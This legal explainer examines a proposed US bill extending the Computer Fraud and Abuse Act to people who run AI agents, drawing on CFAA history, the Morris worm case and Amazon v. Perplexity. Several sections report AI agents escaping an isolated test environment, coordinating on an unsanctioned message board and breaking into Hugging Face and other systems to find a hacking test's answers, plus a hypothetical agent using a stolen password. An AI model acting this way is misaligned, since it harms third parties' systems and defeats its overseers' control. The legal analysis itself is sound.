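# The AI Agent Accountability Act: extending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to people who run AI agents

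## What the bill proposes and what prompted it

The AI Agent Accountability Act is a proposed US law that would make anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, if the agent recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced it on October 1, 2026. In the preceding months, AI companies had disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers without being told to.

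The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization and, in separate offences, to damage one. It also lets some victims sue for their losses. Congress wrote the CFAA with human intruders in mind, and its offences depend heavily on what the intruder meant or knew, so it is hard to apply to an intrusion that no human intended. The bill's rule for people who run agents, the operator provision, is meant to address this problem.

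### Agents, operators and developers

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps, including on other people's computers. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent logs into applications, browses the web, writes and runs code and sends emails, sometimes for hours with nobody watching, as the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains. To do this, it needs credentials and accounts, and occasionally payment details. A manager who tells an agent to reconcile the month's invoices does not choose which files it opens or what it tries next when a password fails, and may learn how it did the job only afterwards, if at all.

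The word "agent" can mislead, because in law an agent is a person who acts on another's behalf. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent.

The operator is the person or organisation that runs an AI agent, and the developer is the one that builds it. If an accounting firm subscribes to an invoice-checking agent, the firm is an operator and the AI company that trained the underlying model is a developer. The roles are often less clear, since a vendor may package somebody else's model into a product, and an employee may switch that product on without the IT department knowing. The bill presumably defines "operator" itself, and its definition could be wider or narrower than this one. A developer that runs its own agent, for instance to test it, is also an operator, as OpenAI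 was in July 2026.

### Four mental states

In criminal law, whether someone is punished for causing harm usually depends on their mental state, or *mens rea*. American law mostly sorts mental states into four grades: intention, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A driver who hits a pedestrian could fall into any of the four.

A driver who steers at someone acts intentionally if his conscious purpose is to hit her. If he drives through a crowd because he has a flight to catch, he injures people knowingly, since he is aware that he will hit them even though he would rather not. A driver who sees children on the kerb outside a school at closing time and speeds past anyway is reckless. He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if he hopes to hit nobody. A driver who fails to notice the school because he is fiddling with the radio is negligent, since a reasonable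 person would have noticed it.

The pedestrian's injuries may be the same in all four cases. For AI agents, the boundary between recklessness and negligence is likely to matter most, because the reckless driver was aware of the danger and the negligent one was not. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor needs evidence that the defendant realised this. If the defendant is a company, the evidence would probably come from internal messages, test results and records of earlier incidents.

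A single offence can also require different mental states for different parts of the same event. Under a rule against knowingly driving a car and recklessly causing injury, for example, the driver must be aware that he is driving, which is rarely in doubt, but need only have been aware of a serious risk that someone would get hurt. The operator provision appears to work the same way, with "knowingly" applying to running the agent and "recklessly" to the damage.

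### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform many developers use to store and share code. On July 21 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been internally testing a combination of advanced models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents escaped and exploited numerous weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems.

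Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, later investigated the attack. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR found that more than 1,200 agents coordinated the attack by exchanging over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them carried it out. Some accounts therefore give the number of agents as 1,200, while others, such as *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), put it in the hundreds.

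Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) identifies the agents' target as Hugging Face's data pipelines, the systems that move and process its data. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI described the episode as "the most severe activity of this kind" that it had found in its models, and traced it mainly to a research model that it used only internally. It said the cause was "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning that the agents broke into another company's computers to finish a difficult assignment.

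Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that no human at OpenAI or any other leading AI company directed or asked its agents to hack anyone, or even suggested it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the lengthy reports on the incident, they would read like a criminal indictment with the defendant's confession included.

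Hugging Face was the best-known of several incidents that senators had in front of them by the end of September. In May an attack involving hundreds of software packages had forced RubyGems, a public registry of code, to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers later linked it to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI has said that it is investigating. Agents also targeted an Australian government website containing health information, and the press has also reported attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties". Johnson says models from other companies, including Anthropic, Meta and Google, have carried out similar hacks.

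### The announcement

Hawley set out his plan in a *Washington Post* op-ed on September 29. That day, President Trump met AI executives, and the White House announced that they had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Hawley wanted something a court could enforce. The next day he chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he argued there that agents are products and that whoever makes a product recklessly should pay for the harm it does. Ohm testified that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws in some of these cases. Hawley and Murphy announced the bill the day after the hearing.

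MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* contains the fullest public summary of the bill. The bill would apply parts of the CFAA to operators if they "knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". The CFAA defines damage as impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Loss covers a victim's reasonable costs, such as investigating a break-in and restoring systems, and harm from interrupted service. The bill would also make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and it would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general go to court to block offending operators and developers.

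The summary does not specify which CFAA provisions would apply to operators. The CFAA both defines crimes and lets victims sue, so the bill would most likely expose operators to both prosecution and lawsuits. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill that way.

Hawley's own account of the rule for operators, whom he calls users, differs from the summary of the bill as announced in a way that could decide cases. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes his op-ed as saying that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", so the person must have been reckless. In the summary, the agent "recklessly causes" the damage. A firm that took every sensible precaution would be safe under Hawley's version but might be liable under the summary, read literally, because it knowingly ran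 the agent. The literal reading is also problematic, because recklessness means consciously disregarding a risk and it is far from clear that software can do that.

The op-ed also proposed a narrower rule for crimes. According to MeriTalk, prosecutors could charge a user who knowingly started an agent and then allowed it to crash systems, steal data or otherwise break the law. "Allow" suggests that the user sees what the agent is doing, or at least could stop it. The October summary does not use the word. Hawley may have intended civil liability for reckless deployment and prosecution for knowing deployment, but this is a guess based on his wording.

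*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language round-up of press reports, gives another version. It describes the bill as an amendment to the CFAA itself that makes operators liable if they know that their agent will recklessly cause hacking harm. This account is translated and second-hand, so it is poor evidence of what the senators drafted. But it does show how easily the meaning of "knowingly" can change from knowing that one is running an agent, which is true of nearly every operator, to foreseeing the damage, which few would admit to.

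The sponsors talk mostly about large companies. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". But the summary of the operator provision mentions no limit to companies of a certain size, or to companies at all. Unless the bill's text sets a threshold that the summary omits, the provision would also cover a dental practice with a scheduling agent and a student running an agent from a laptop.

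### Status

It is uncertain whether Hawley and Murphy have formally introduced the bill in the Senate, which would mean filing the text, after which it would receive a number and normally go to a committee. Hawley's October 1 news release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators announced the legislation. MeriTalk uses "introduce" in its headline and "announced" in its text, while Graham writes that they "have introduced" it. On November 9, Dickinson Wright was still describing the bill as announced and discussing what would happen if it passed. "Announced" is the safer word. Press coverage up to early December 2026 gives no bill number or committee, but reporters often omit such details, so the senators may have filed it anyway.

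The coverage has not quoted any of the bill's operative language either. Every reading of the operator provision is therefore based on a summary, and a conclusion that depends on a particular word in that summary, such as "knowingly", "recklessly" or "run", may not hold for the bill's actual text.

Congress had little time left to pass the bill. It had not passed any federal AI law by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, and was out of session until after the November midterm elections. The conservative site RedState, which opposes the bill, predicted in *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) that no such proposal would advance so late in the term. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce a new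 bill, which could be worded differently.

The AI Agent Accountability Act could be confused with the similarly named AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, which Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced on July 21, the day of OpenAI's disclosure. Warner's bill mainly concerns giving agents access to online platforms on fair and secure terms. A one-page outline of the draft from Warner's office (2026) proposes, among other things, a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents.

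## What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires today

Under the CFAA, a prosecutor usually has to prove that the defendant meant to enter a computer without permission. What the defendant meant to do to the computer once inside often doesn't affect whether he is guilty, though it can affect the sentence. So Ohm's point about intent doesn't mean that the CFAA punishes only people who meant to do harm.

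The CFAA is § 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which covers crimes and criminal procedure. Subsection (a) lists offences in seven numbered paragraphs. Some have little to do with AI agents, such as passing on classified information or trafficking in passwords. A break-in by an agent would more likely fall under paragraph (a)(2) (obtaining information), (a)(4) (fraud) or (a)(5) (damage).

### Obtaining information and fraud

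Paragraph (a)(2) applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains certain information, including financial records held by banks, information from federal agencies and information from any "protected computer". A computer is protected if people use it in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, or in a way that affects either. Nearly every computer on the internet therefore qualifies, and this last category covers most of what the others cover.

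A person accesses a computer without authorization if they have no permission to use it, and exceeds authorized access if they have permission but use that access to obtain or alter information they are not entitled to. For example, a payroll clerk with her own login would exceed authorized access by getting into a colleague's account on the same system.

The word "intentionally" applies to the access, and the paragraph attaches no separate mental state to obtaining the information. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), a report on the bill that gave the paragraph much of its present wording, explains that merely observing data counts as obtaining it. An intruder who opens and reads one file on a company's server has committed the offence, even if he didn't copy or damage anything.

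Fraud is harder to prove. Under (a)(4), the defendant must enter the computer "knowingly and with intent to defraud", and the entry must further the fraud and bring him something of value. If all he gained was the use of the computer itself, that use must be worth more than $5,000 in a year. The Senate Judiciary Committee wanted the offence to cover frauds in which the computer was integral, not those in which the defendant merely used one to add up his expected proceeds. A person who breaks in out of curiosity, or to get a job done faster, may well commit the information offence, but he commits fraud under (a)(4) only if he also intends to cheat someone.

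### The damage offences

Paragraph (a)(5) contains separate offences for causing damage intentionally, causing it recklessly, and causing damage for which the paragraph specifies no mental state. Each offence requires an initial act that results in harm.

| Offence | First act | Mental state for the first act | Result | Mental state for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Knowingly | Damage, without authorization, to a protected computer | Intentionally |
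| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a protected computer without authorization | Intentionally | Damage | Recklessly |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a protected computer without authorization | Intentionally | Damage and loss | None stated |

Suppose a man deliberately breaks into a hospital's network by guessing a password and, while looking around, sends a command that takes down the appointment system. If he wanted the system to go down, he has committed the intentional-damage offence in (A). If he knew that the command might well crash it and sent it anyway, he has committed the reckless-damage offence in (B). If he did not expect the crash, he is still guilty under (C) if the hospital suffered loss as well as damage.

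If one of the hospital's own technicians brings down the same system with a careless update, she commits none of these offences, however much the repair costs. (B) and (C) don't apply because she had permission to be on the machine, and (A) doesn't apply because she did not mean to cause damage. This is true even if she ignored an obvious warning. The CFAA already punishes reckless and even accidental damage, but only when an intruder causes it.

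Subparagraph (A) is the exception because it does not require unauthorized access. It therefore covers an employee who plants destructive code on a server he is allowed to use, but the prosecutor must prove that he intended the damage.

Section 1030 defines fourteen terms, from "computer" to "voting system", but not "access", "without authorization" or any mental state. Courts have had to work out how far a word such as "intentionally" reaches, partly by comparing successive versions of the statute.

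### From "knowingly" to "intentionally"

In 1984, Congress passed the first federal computer crime statute, which covered people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorization. The *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* amended that statute, replacing "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the paragraph on obtaining information.

The Senate Judiciary Committee gave two reasons for changing "knowingly" to "intentionally". It wanted to punish deliberate break-ins, not "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" ones. It also thought that "knowingly" might work badly for computers in particular, because a person who is practically certain of a result causes it knowingly, even if he does not want it. The committee imagined someone who signs on to a terminal he is allowed to use and then strays into another person's file. Because he signed on knowingly, a jury might infer that he had been practically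 certain such a slip could happen, and convict him for "stumbling into" the file. To find that he acted intentionally, the jury would have to conclude that entering without permission was his "conscious objective".

The committee wanted to punish human intruders, who were often young. Its report describes the "414 Gang", a group of adolescents who got into the computer system of the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York in 1983. They gained access to the radiation treatment records of 6,000 past and present patients and could have altered the doses.

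The committee also expected anyone who got into another person's files by mistake to withdraw at once. It considered deliberately staying an intentional crime, even if the person formed the intent only after getting in. This passage could matter to an operator who notices halfway through a task that an AI agent is in somebody else's system and lets it continue. The passage would help a prosecutor only if the agent's access counted as the operator's own.

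### United States v. Morris

The 1986 Act also created a new damage offence. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide which parts of that offence the word "intentionally" applied to. The case is still relevant to AI agents because it concerned a program that did far more harm than its author wanted.

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University, began writing a program to show how weak security was on the internet, which then linked university, government and military computers. The program was a worm that copied itself from one computer to the next. It could get in through errors in an email program and in a program that gave out information about a computer's users. It could also exploit a feature that let people on a trusted machine use another without a password, or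 guess passwords in rapid succession.

Morris did not want the worm to crash anything, since a crash would give it away. He designed it to use little computing time and to check whether a machine already had a copy. If the machine returned a "yes", the worm would normally not install another. Morris realised that other programmers could block the worm by making their machines return a false "yes", so he had it copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". But he badly underestimated how often the worm would make this check.

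Morris released the worm on November 2 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide that it came from Cornell. It spread much faster than he had expected, and machines around the country crashed or froze. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The estimated cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. A jury convicted Morris. The trial court did not send him to prison, but it gave him three years' probation and 400 hours of community service, fined him $10,050 and made him pay for his own supervision.

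The offence at the time applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and in doing so damages information or prevents authorized use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Federal interest computers were a narrower category than today's protected computers. Morris argued on appeal that "intentionally" applied to the whole sentence, and that the government therefore had to prove he had meant to stop people from using their computers, which he plainly had not.

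The government replied that "intentionally" applied only to the access, because a comma after "authorization" separated the access from the damage. The Second Circuit did not think punctuation could settle the matter. Courts had often applied a mental state requirement to later parts of a sentence, as the Supreme Court had done with a food stamp statute. The judges turned instead to the drafting history.

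The 1984 version used "knowingly" twice, once before the access and again before the words about using, modifying or destroying information. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only once, before the access. The government argued that Congress had made the mental state for access stricter and dropped the one for damage. Morris replied that other paragraphs repeated the mental state only because they used a different one for each part, and that Congress had no need to repeat a mental state it wanted to apply throughout. The court found this plausible for those paragraphs but not for the one he was charged under, because its 1984 version had repeated the same word.

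The purpose of the 1986 change supported the same reading. The Senate committee had wanted to protect people who enter someone else's computer by accident, and requiring a stricter mental state for the entry was enough to do that. The court concluded that the government had to prove that Morris intended the unauthorized access, but not that he intended the damage.

Some of the legislative history supported Morris. The Senate report described the new offence as one for people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and the House committee called it a "malicious damage" felony. The court treated such phrases as isolated remarks that could not outweigh the statute's wording and structure. A different panel might have given them more weight, but Congress later wrote much the same result into the statute.

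Morris also argued that he had not accessed anything "without authorization". He had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley that could send mail to others on the network, so he claimed that at most he had exceeded his authorized access. The court rejected this too, because he had used a hole in the email program to get into other people's machines, rather than using the program to send or read mail. The worm was also designed to spread to computers where he had no account, in part by guessing passwords.

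Morris's miscalculation was no defence to the damage, because he had designed the worm to break in. An operator whose agent breaks in without being asked to could argue, as Morris could not, that no human intended any entry.

If the same thing happened today, a prosecutor could charge the offence in (C), which requires no mental state about damage. The reckless-damage offence in (B) would be harder to prove. Morris's program checked for existing copies of itself, which shows he knew that too many could crash a machine. But he may have thought the check dealt with that danger, in which case he was careless rather than reckless.

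### The amendments of 1994 and 1996

Congress abandoned the scheme only three years after the court interpreted it. The 1986 damage offence applied only to intruders, so an employee who deliberately sabotaged a system he was allowed to use did not commit it. The 1994 amendment, reproduced in *Computer Crime Provision of the Crime Bill*, removed the requirement of unauthorized access. Liability instead depended on whether the defendant had knowingly caused the transmission of a program, code or command, and on his state of mind about the consequences.

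A person who intended damage could be guilty of the more serious of two new offences. One who acted "with reckless disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of damage could be guilty of a misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year in prison. For the reckless offence, the harmful part of the transmission had to reach the computer without the knowledge and authorization of the people responsible for that computer. The transmission also had to cause at least $1,000 in loss or damage, or affect somebody's medical care. Victims could sue over the intentional offence but not over the reckless one.

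The reckless offence of 1994 is the closest precedent in the CFAA's history for the operator provision. According to the public summary, the provision would also combine a knowing first act, which may be innocent, with recklessness about damage. The summary mentions no requirement that anyone intend to break in. President Clinton signed the amendment creating the 1994 offence in September of that year, and the law that replaced it took effect in October 1996.

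The 1994 wording was too broad in one respect and too narrow in another. It could criminalise careless employees, since copying a file from a floppy disk to an office computer without first scanning it for viruses was arguably reckless. But an intruder who broke in on purpose and negligently caused damage no longer committed a damage offence, although he would have under the 1986 version as the court read it in *Morris*.

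In 1996 Congress replaced the two offences with the three in the table, which have changed little since, apart from the addition of "and loss" to (C). The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996), explains why it treats insiders and intruders so differently. People with permission to use a computer would be criminally liable only if they intended to damage it, while intruders would be liable for any damage, even if they caused it "negligently or accidentally". The committee wrote that when somebody breaks in, "it is the intentional act of trespass that makes the conduct criminal". It thought that excusing intruders who caused damage by accident would invite hackers to break in.

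This reasoning explains why the CFAA requires no mental state for damage in (C). The intruder has already done wrong by entering, so Congress was willing to make him bear the risk of what followed. This argument does not easily extend to someone who has merely started a program for a lawful purpose, and for that person the 1996 law required intent to cause damage.

The 1996 amendments also widened the offence of obtaining information. Paragraph (a)(2) had protected mainly financial and credit records. Congress extended it to information from federal agencies and from any protected computer, though for protected computers the conduct had to involve an interstate or foreign communication, a condition Congress has since removed. Today, an intruder who intended the access can therefore commit a federal crime by reading almost anything, even if he causes no damage.

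### The Justice Department's charging policy

The statute also leaves unclear whether a person is liable if he means to access a particular computer but wrongly believes he has permission. The 1986 committee report suggests that he is not, since it describes the target as people with a "clear intent to enter, without proper authorization". Federal prosecutors follow a more explicit rule in the Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of their manual whose current wording dates from May 2022.

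Under this policy, prosecutors will not charge anyone with access without authorization unless, at the time, he "knew of the facts" that made the access unauthorized. He need not have known the law. Someone who logs in with a password he knows is stolen knows the relevant fact, even if he has never heard of the CFAA. The rule covers the offences of fraud and obtaining information, and the damage offences in (B) and (C), but not the one in (A), which does not depend on unauthorized access.

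The Justice Department lists several ways to prove this awareness. Prosecutors can show that the computer had a technical barrier meant to keep people out, even if it failed, or that somebody explicitly told the defendant to stay away. They can also use the defendant's own words or behaviour to show that he knew. Morris's choice of a computer at another university might have been evidence of this kind.

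The policy is narrower still for people who exceed the access they have. The computer must be divided into areas by code or configuration, and the defendant must have entered an area that was entirely closed to him. Breaking a public website's terms of service is not enough, so sending a program to a site whose terms forbid automated visitors will not by itself lead to a charge of exceeding authorized access. This changes if the site's owner expressly revokes permission, for instance in a cease-and-desist letter that the defendant receives and understands.

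Even when prosecutors can prove all this, they must consider whether a case is worth bringing. They weigh the sensitivity of the computer, the harm and the need for deterrence, which may be greater if the crime involves a new technique. They should decline to prosecute good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also consult the Justice Department's computer crime specialists before bringing charges.

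The policy's timing requirement may be the greatest obstacle to prosecuting people over intrusions by AI agents. A company that learns from its logs a week later that its agent broke into a system may know every relevant fact by then, but it did not know them during the break-in. The policy is only internal guidance, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress, and defendants cannot enforce it in court. It also does not restrict victims who sue under the CFAA, although they must still prove that the defendant violated the statute, including whatever intent the offence requires.

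## Whether present law reaches an operator whose agent breaks in unasked

To hold an operator liable under the CFAA for an agent's break-in, a prosecutor or victim usually has to show that the operator accessed the computer and intended to do so without authorization. With a human intruder, the same evidence tends to prove both, because someone who types in a stolen password has entered the system and clearly meant to. But if a company's agent types in the password, the company may have accessed the system without anyone who works there intending it.

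The intentional-damage offence in (a)(5)(A) needs no access, but it requires intent to cause damage, which an operator in this position lacks as well.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered who accesses a website when an agent does the browsing. But law firms cited in The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* say the courts have yet to consider how to establish intent when software breaks in by itself.

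### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent called the Assistant. A user can tell the Assistant to buy toilet paper on Amazon, and it will find some and order it through the user's account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Amazon also tried to block the Assistant and sent a cease-and-desist letter. Perplexity carried on and declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

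Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under paragraph (a)(2) of the CFAA, the offence of obtaining information, and under a similar California statute. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while a case is pending. She thought the question was close, but found that Perplexity was probably entering customers' accounts with their permission and without Amazon's, and that it needed Amazon's. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set the injunction aside.

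The appeal depended on how Comet works. Comet is a browser that runs on the user's computer. Its Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser then contacts Amazon. Perplexity argued that none of its own computers had ever entered Amazon's, and that any intent to enter belonged to the user who gave the order. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they directed the Assistant through password-protected pages.

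According to the law firm WSGR, the court first asked whether Perplexity communicated directly with Amazon's servers, and found that it did not. The court then asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant as a tool to get in, and concluded that the user had. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entry. The Assistant could not be the one who entered either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or an organisation, and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

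The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied even though Amazon's suit was civil, because the same words define the crime and the civil claim. The judges worried that if Perplexity had broken into Amazon, a customer who used the Assistant to order toilet paper might have conspired in the break-in or abetted it. They thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose shoppers to prosecution.

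The Ninth Circuit had earlier reached the opposite result in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), holding a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook even though users had agreed to let it into their accounts. The judges in the Amazon case distinguished that decision partly because Power Ventures' own systems had caused the messages, without going through a user's machine. So an AI company's liability may depend on whose computer contacts the website, which has little to do with how much harm the agent does or how closely anyone supervises it.

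The ruling is also provisional. The judges assessed only how likely Amazon was to win on the evidence so far, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the district court without deciding whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering, or whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, but on September 10 the court rejected its latest bid to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Other appeals courts do not have to follow the decision.

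### When the user asked for nothing unlawful

Perplexity's users had Amazon accounts and told the Assistant to go in and buy something. The judges had to decide whose access it was, but not whether anyone had intended it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling and noted that difficult questions about an AI's "intent" had been irrelevant to it.

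Suppose an accounting firm tells its agent to reconcile the month's invoices. A supplier's website rejects the firm's password, so the agent finds another customer's password in an old email and uses it to log in. On a broad reading of the Ninth Circuit's Perplexity decision, the firm has accessed the other customer's account, because the agent is its tool. On a narrower reading, Perplexity's users accessed Amazon because they had sent the Assistant there. That reasoning would not cover the firm, which did not send its agent to the other customer's account. The decision is compatible with either reading, since Perplexity's users both used the tool and chose where it went.

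Where the software runs could also matter. If the firm's agent runs on the developer's servers, those servers may contact the supplier directly, whereas Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. Commenting on the ruling alongside McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what providers do for their users. He says a provider that crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line" will become the legally relevant actor.

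The Hugging Face intrusion is simpler in this respect because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and set their task, so a court could not attribute the access to a separate user. If using a tool to enter a computer counts as entering it, OpenAI probably entered Hugging Face's. OpenAI could object that it was no longer using the agents once they had escaped. But Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, an article that largely welcomes the ruling, argues that it should do little to help OpenAI, because telling an agent to reach a goal by any means necessary and then failing to contain it is very different from asking a browser to reorder toilet paper. The article predicts that intent will be the main obstacle to liability.

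### The agent as a tool or as an employee

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and set them problems from ExploitGym, a public hacking test by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. The test environment's only link to the outside was third-party software that let the models download what they needed. The models found a flaw in that software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

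If someone orders an agent to steal files from a rival's server, he supplies the intent and the agent is his tool. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), thinks the CFAA would apply to him much as it does to any other hacker. OpenAI gave no such order. It wanted its models to hack, but only within a test that it controlled. Treating the agents as tools may therefore establish that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers, but not that it intended to.

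One response is to look for intent in the models themselves. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* points out that the models were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face's systems. It cites a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that the law should understand intent by its function, not its metaphysics. But the defendant would be OpenAI, so a prosecutor would still need a reason to attribute the models' intent to the company.

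An American company can be criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, even if it told them not to. This is why Paul Ohm's suggestion of replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" is effective. If 700 employees had broken into Hugging Face to finish an assignment, OpenAI would face a serious risk of criminal liability.

But the rule requires a person who committed the crime, and software is not a person under the CFAA, at least in the Ninth Circuit. A court that adopted Ohm's comparison as a legal rule would have to explain why it treats an agent as a tool when deciding who entered the computer but as an employee when deciding who intended to enter it.

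Comparing an agent to an employee could also produce odd results. In July, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. According to Techdirt, some prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. An employee who believed that a network was simulated would not intend to enter a real one. Anthropic might then escape liability because it had given its agents false information, while OpenAI would be liable because its agents knew the network was real.

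### Causing another to act

A general provision of federal criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if he did it himself. For example, a contractor who gives false figures to an unsuspecting clerk, knowing that she will send them to a federal agency, can be guilty of making the false statement even though the clerk is innocent.

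Under this rule, a prosecutor would not have to prove that the agent had a guilty mind, or any mind. The rule might also help if a court decided that an operator does not itself "access" the computers its agent enters. But courts generally require the person who causes the act to have the mental state for the underlying offence, and "willfully" would be hard to reconcile with an accident. The contractor is guilty because he knew the figures were false and wanted the clerk to submit them. Just Security, a law and policy journal, similarly writes that secondary criminal liability requires deliberate participation, and that inadvertence or negligence is not enough.

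The intrusion would not have happened without OpenAI's test, so OpenAI caused it in the ordinary sense. But to use § 2(b), a prosecutor would need evidence that someone at the company wanted the models to enter a stranger's computers.

### Wilful blindness

A defendant who takes care not to find out what he is doing may still be liable. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The Supreme Court held that a person counts as knowing a fact if he believes there is a high probability that it is true and deliberately avoids confirming it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness, in which a person knows of a serious risk but takes no steps to stay ignorant.

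Alston & Bird thinks the doctrine could become important for companies that give a capable agent a broad goal and avoid asking how it gets results. For instance, an operator might switch off an agent's activity log after a security engineer warns that the agent keeps obtaining data it should not have.

Little that is known about the Hugging Face intrusion suggests deliberate avoidance of knowledge. OpenAI was running a test to find out what its models could do, which is close to the opposite. OpenAI took several days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion to say publicly that its models were responsible, but that delay was not deliberate avoidance unless internal records show that somebody chose not to look.

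Even in a stronger case, wilful blindness substitutes only for knowledge, and the CFAA requires intentional access. An operator that suspects its agent of breaking in and avoids finding out may not have the break-in as its conscious objective. The doctrine would be more useful against someone who deliberately sends an agent into a particular system and avoids learning that he has no right to be there. He intends the access, and wilful blindness could supply the knowledge that it was unauthorized.

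### Knowledge from earlier incidents

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it had no idea what its agents might do. He thinks it becomes difficult to argue after the second, third or fourth incident that another was not "at a minimum knowing". He acknowledged that applying the CFAA to these hacks could be complicated.

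On this view, the order of events matters. Alston & Bird describe the Hugging Face attack as one of the first publicly documented intrusions of its kind, and perhaps the clearest. Independent researchers connected the May attack on RubyGems to OpenAI's agents only later. Unless OpenAI already knew about that attack or a similar one, Kajunju's argument does not apply to OpenAI in July. The argument is much stronger for intrusions that began after the disclosure, such as the one involving the Australian government's health website.

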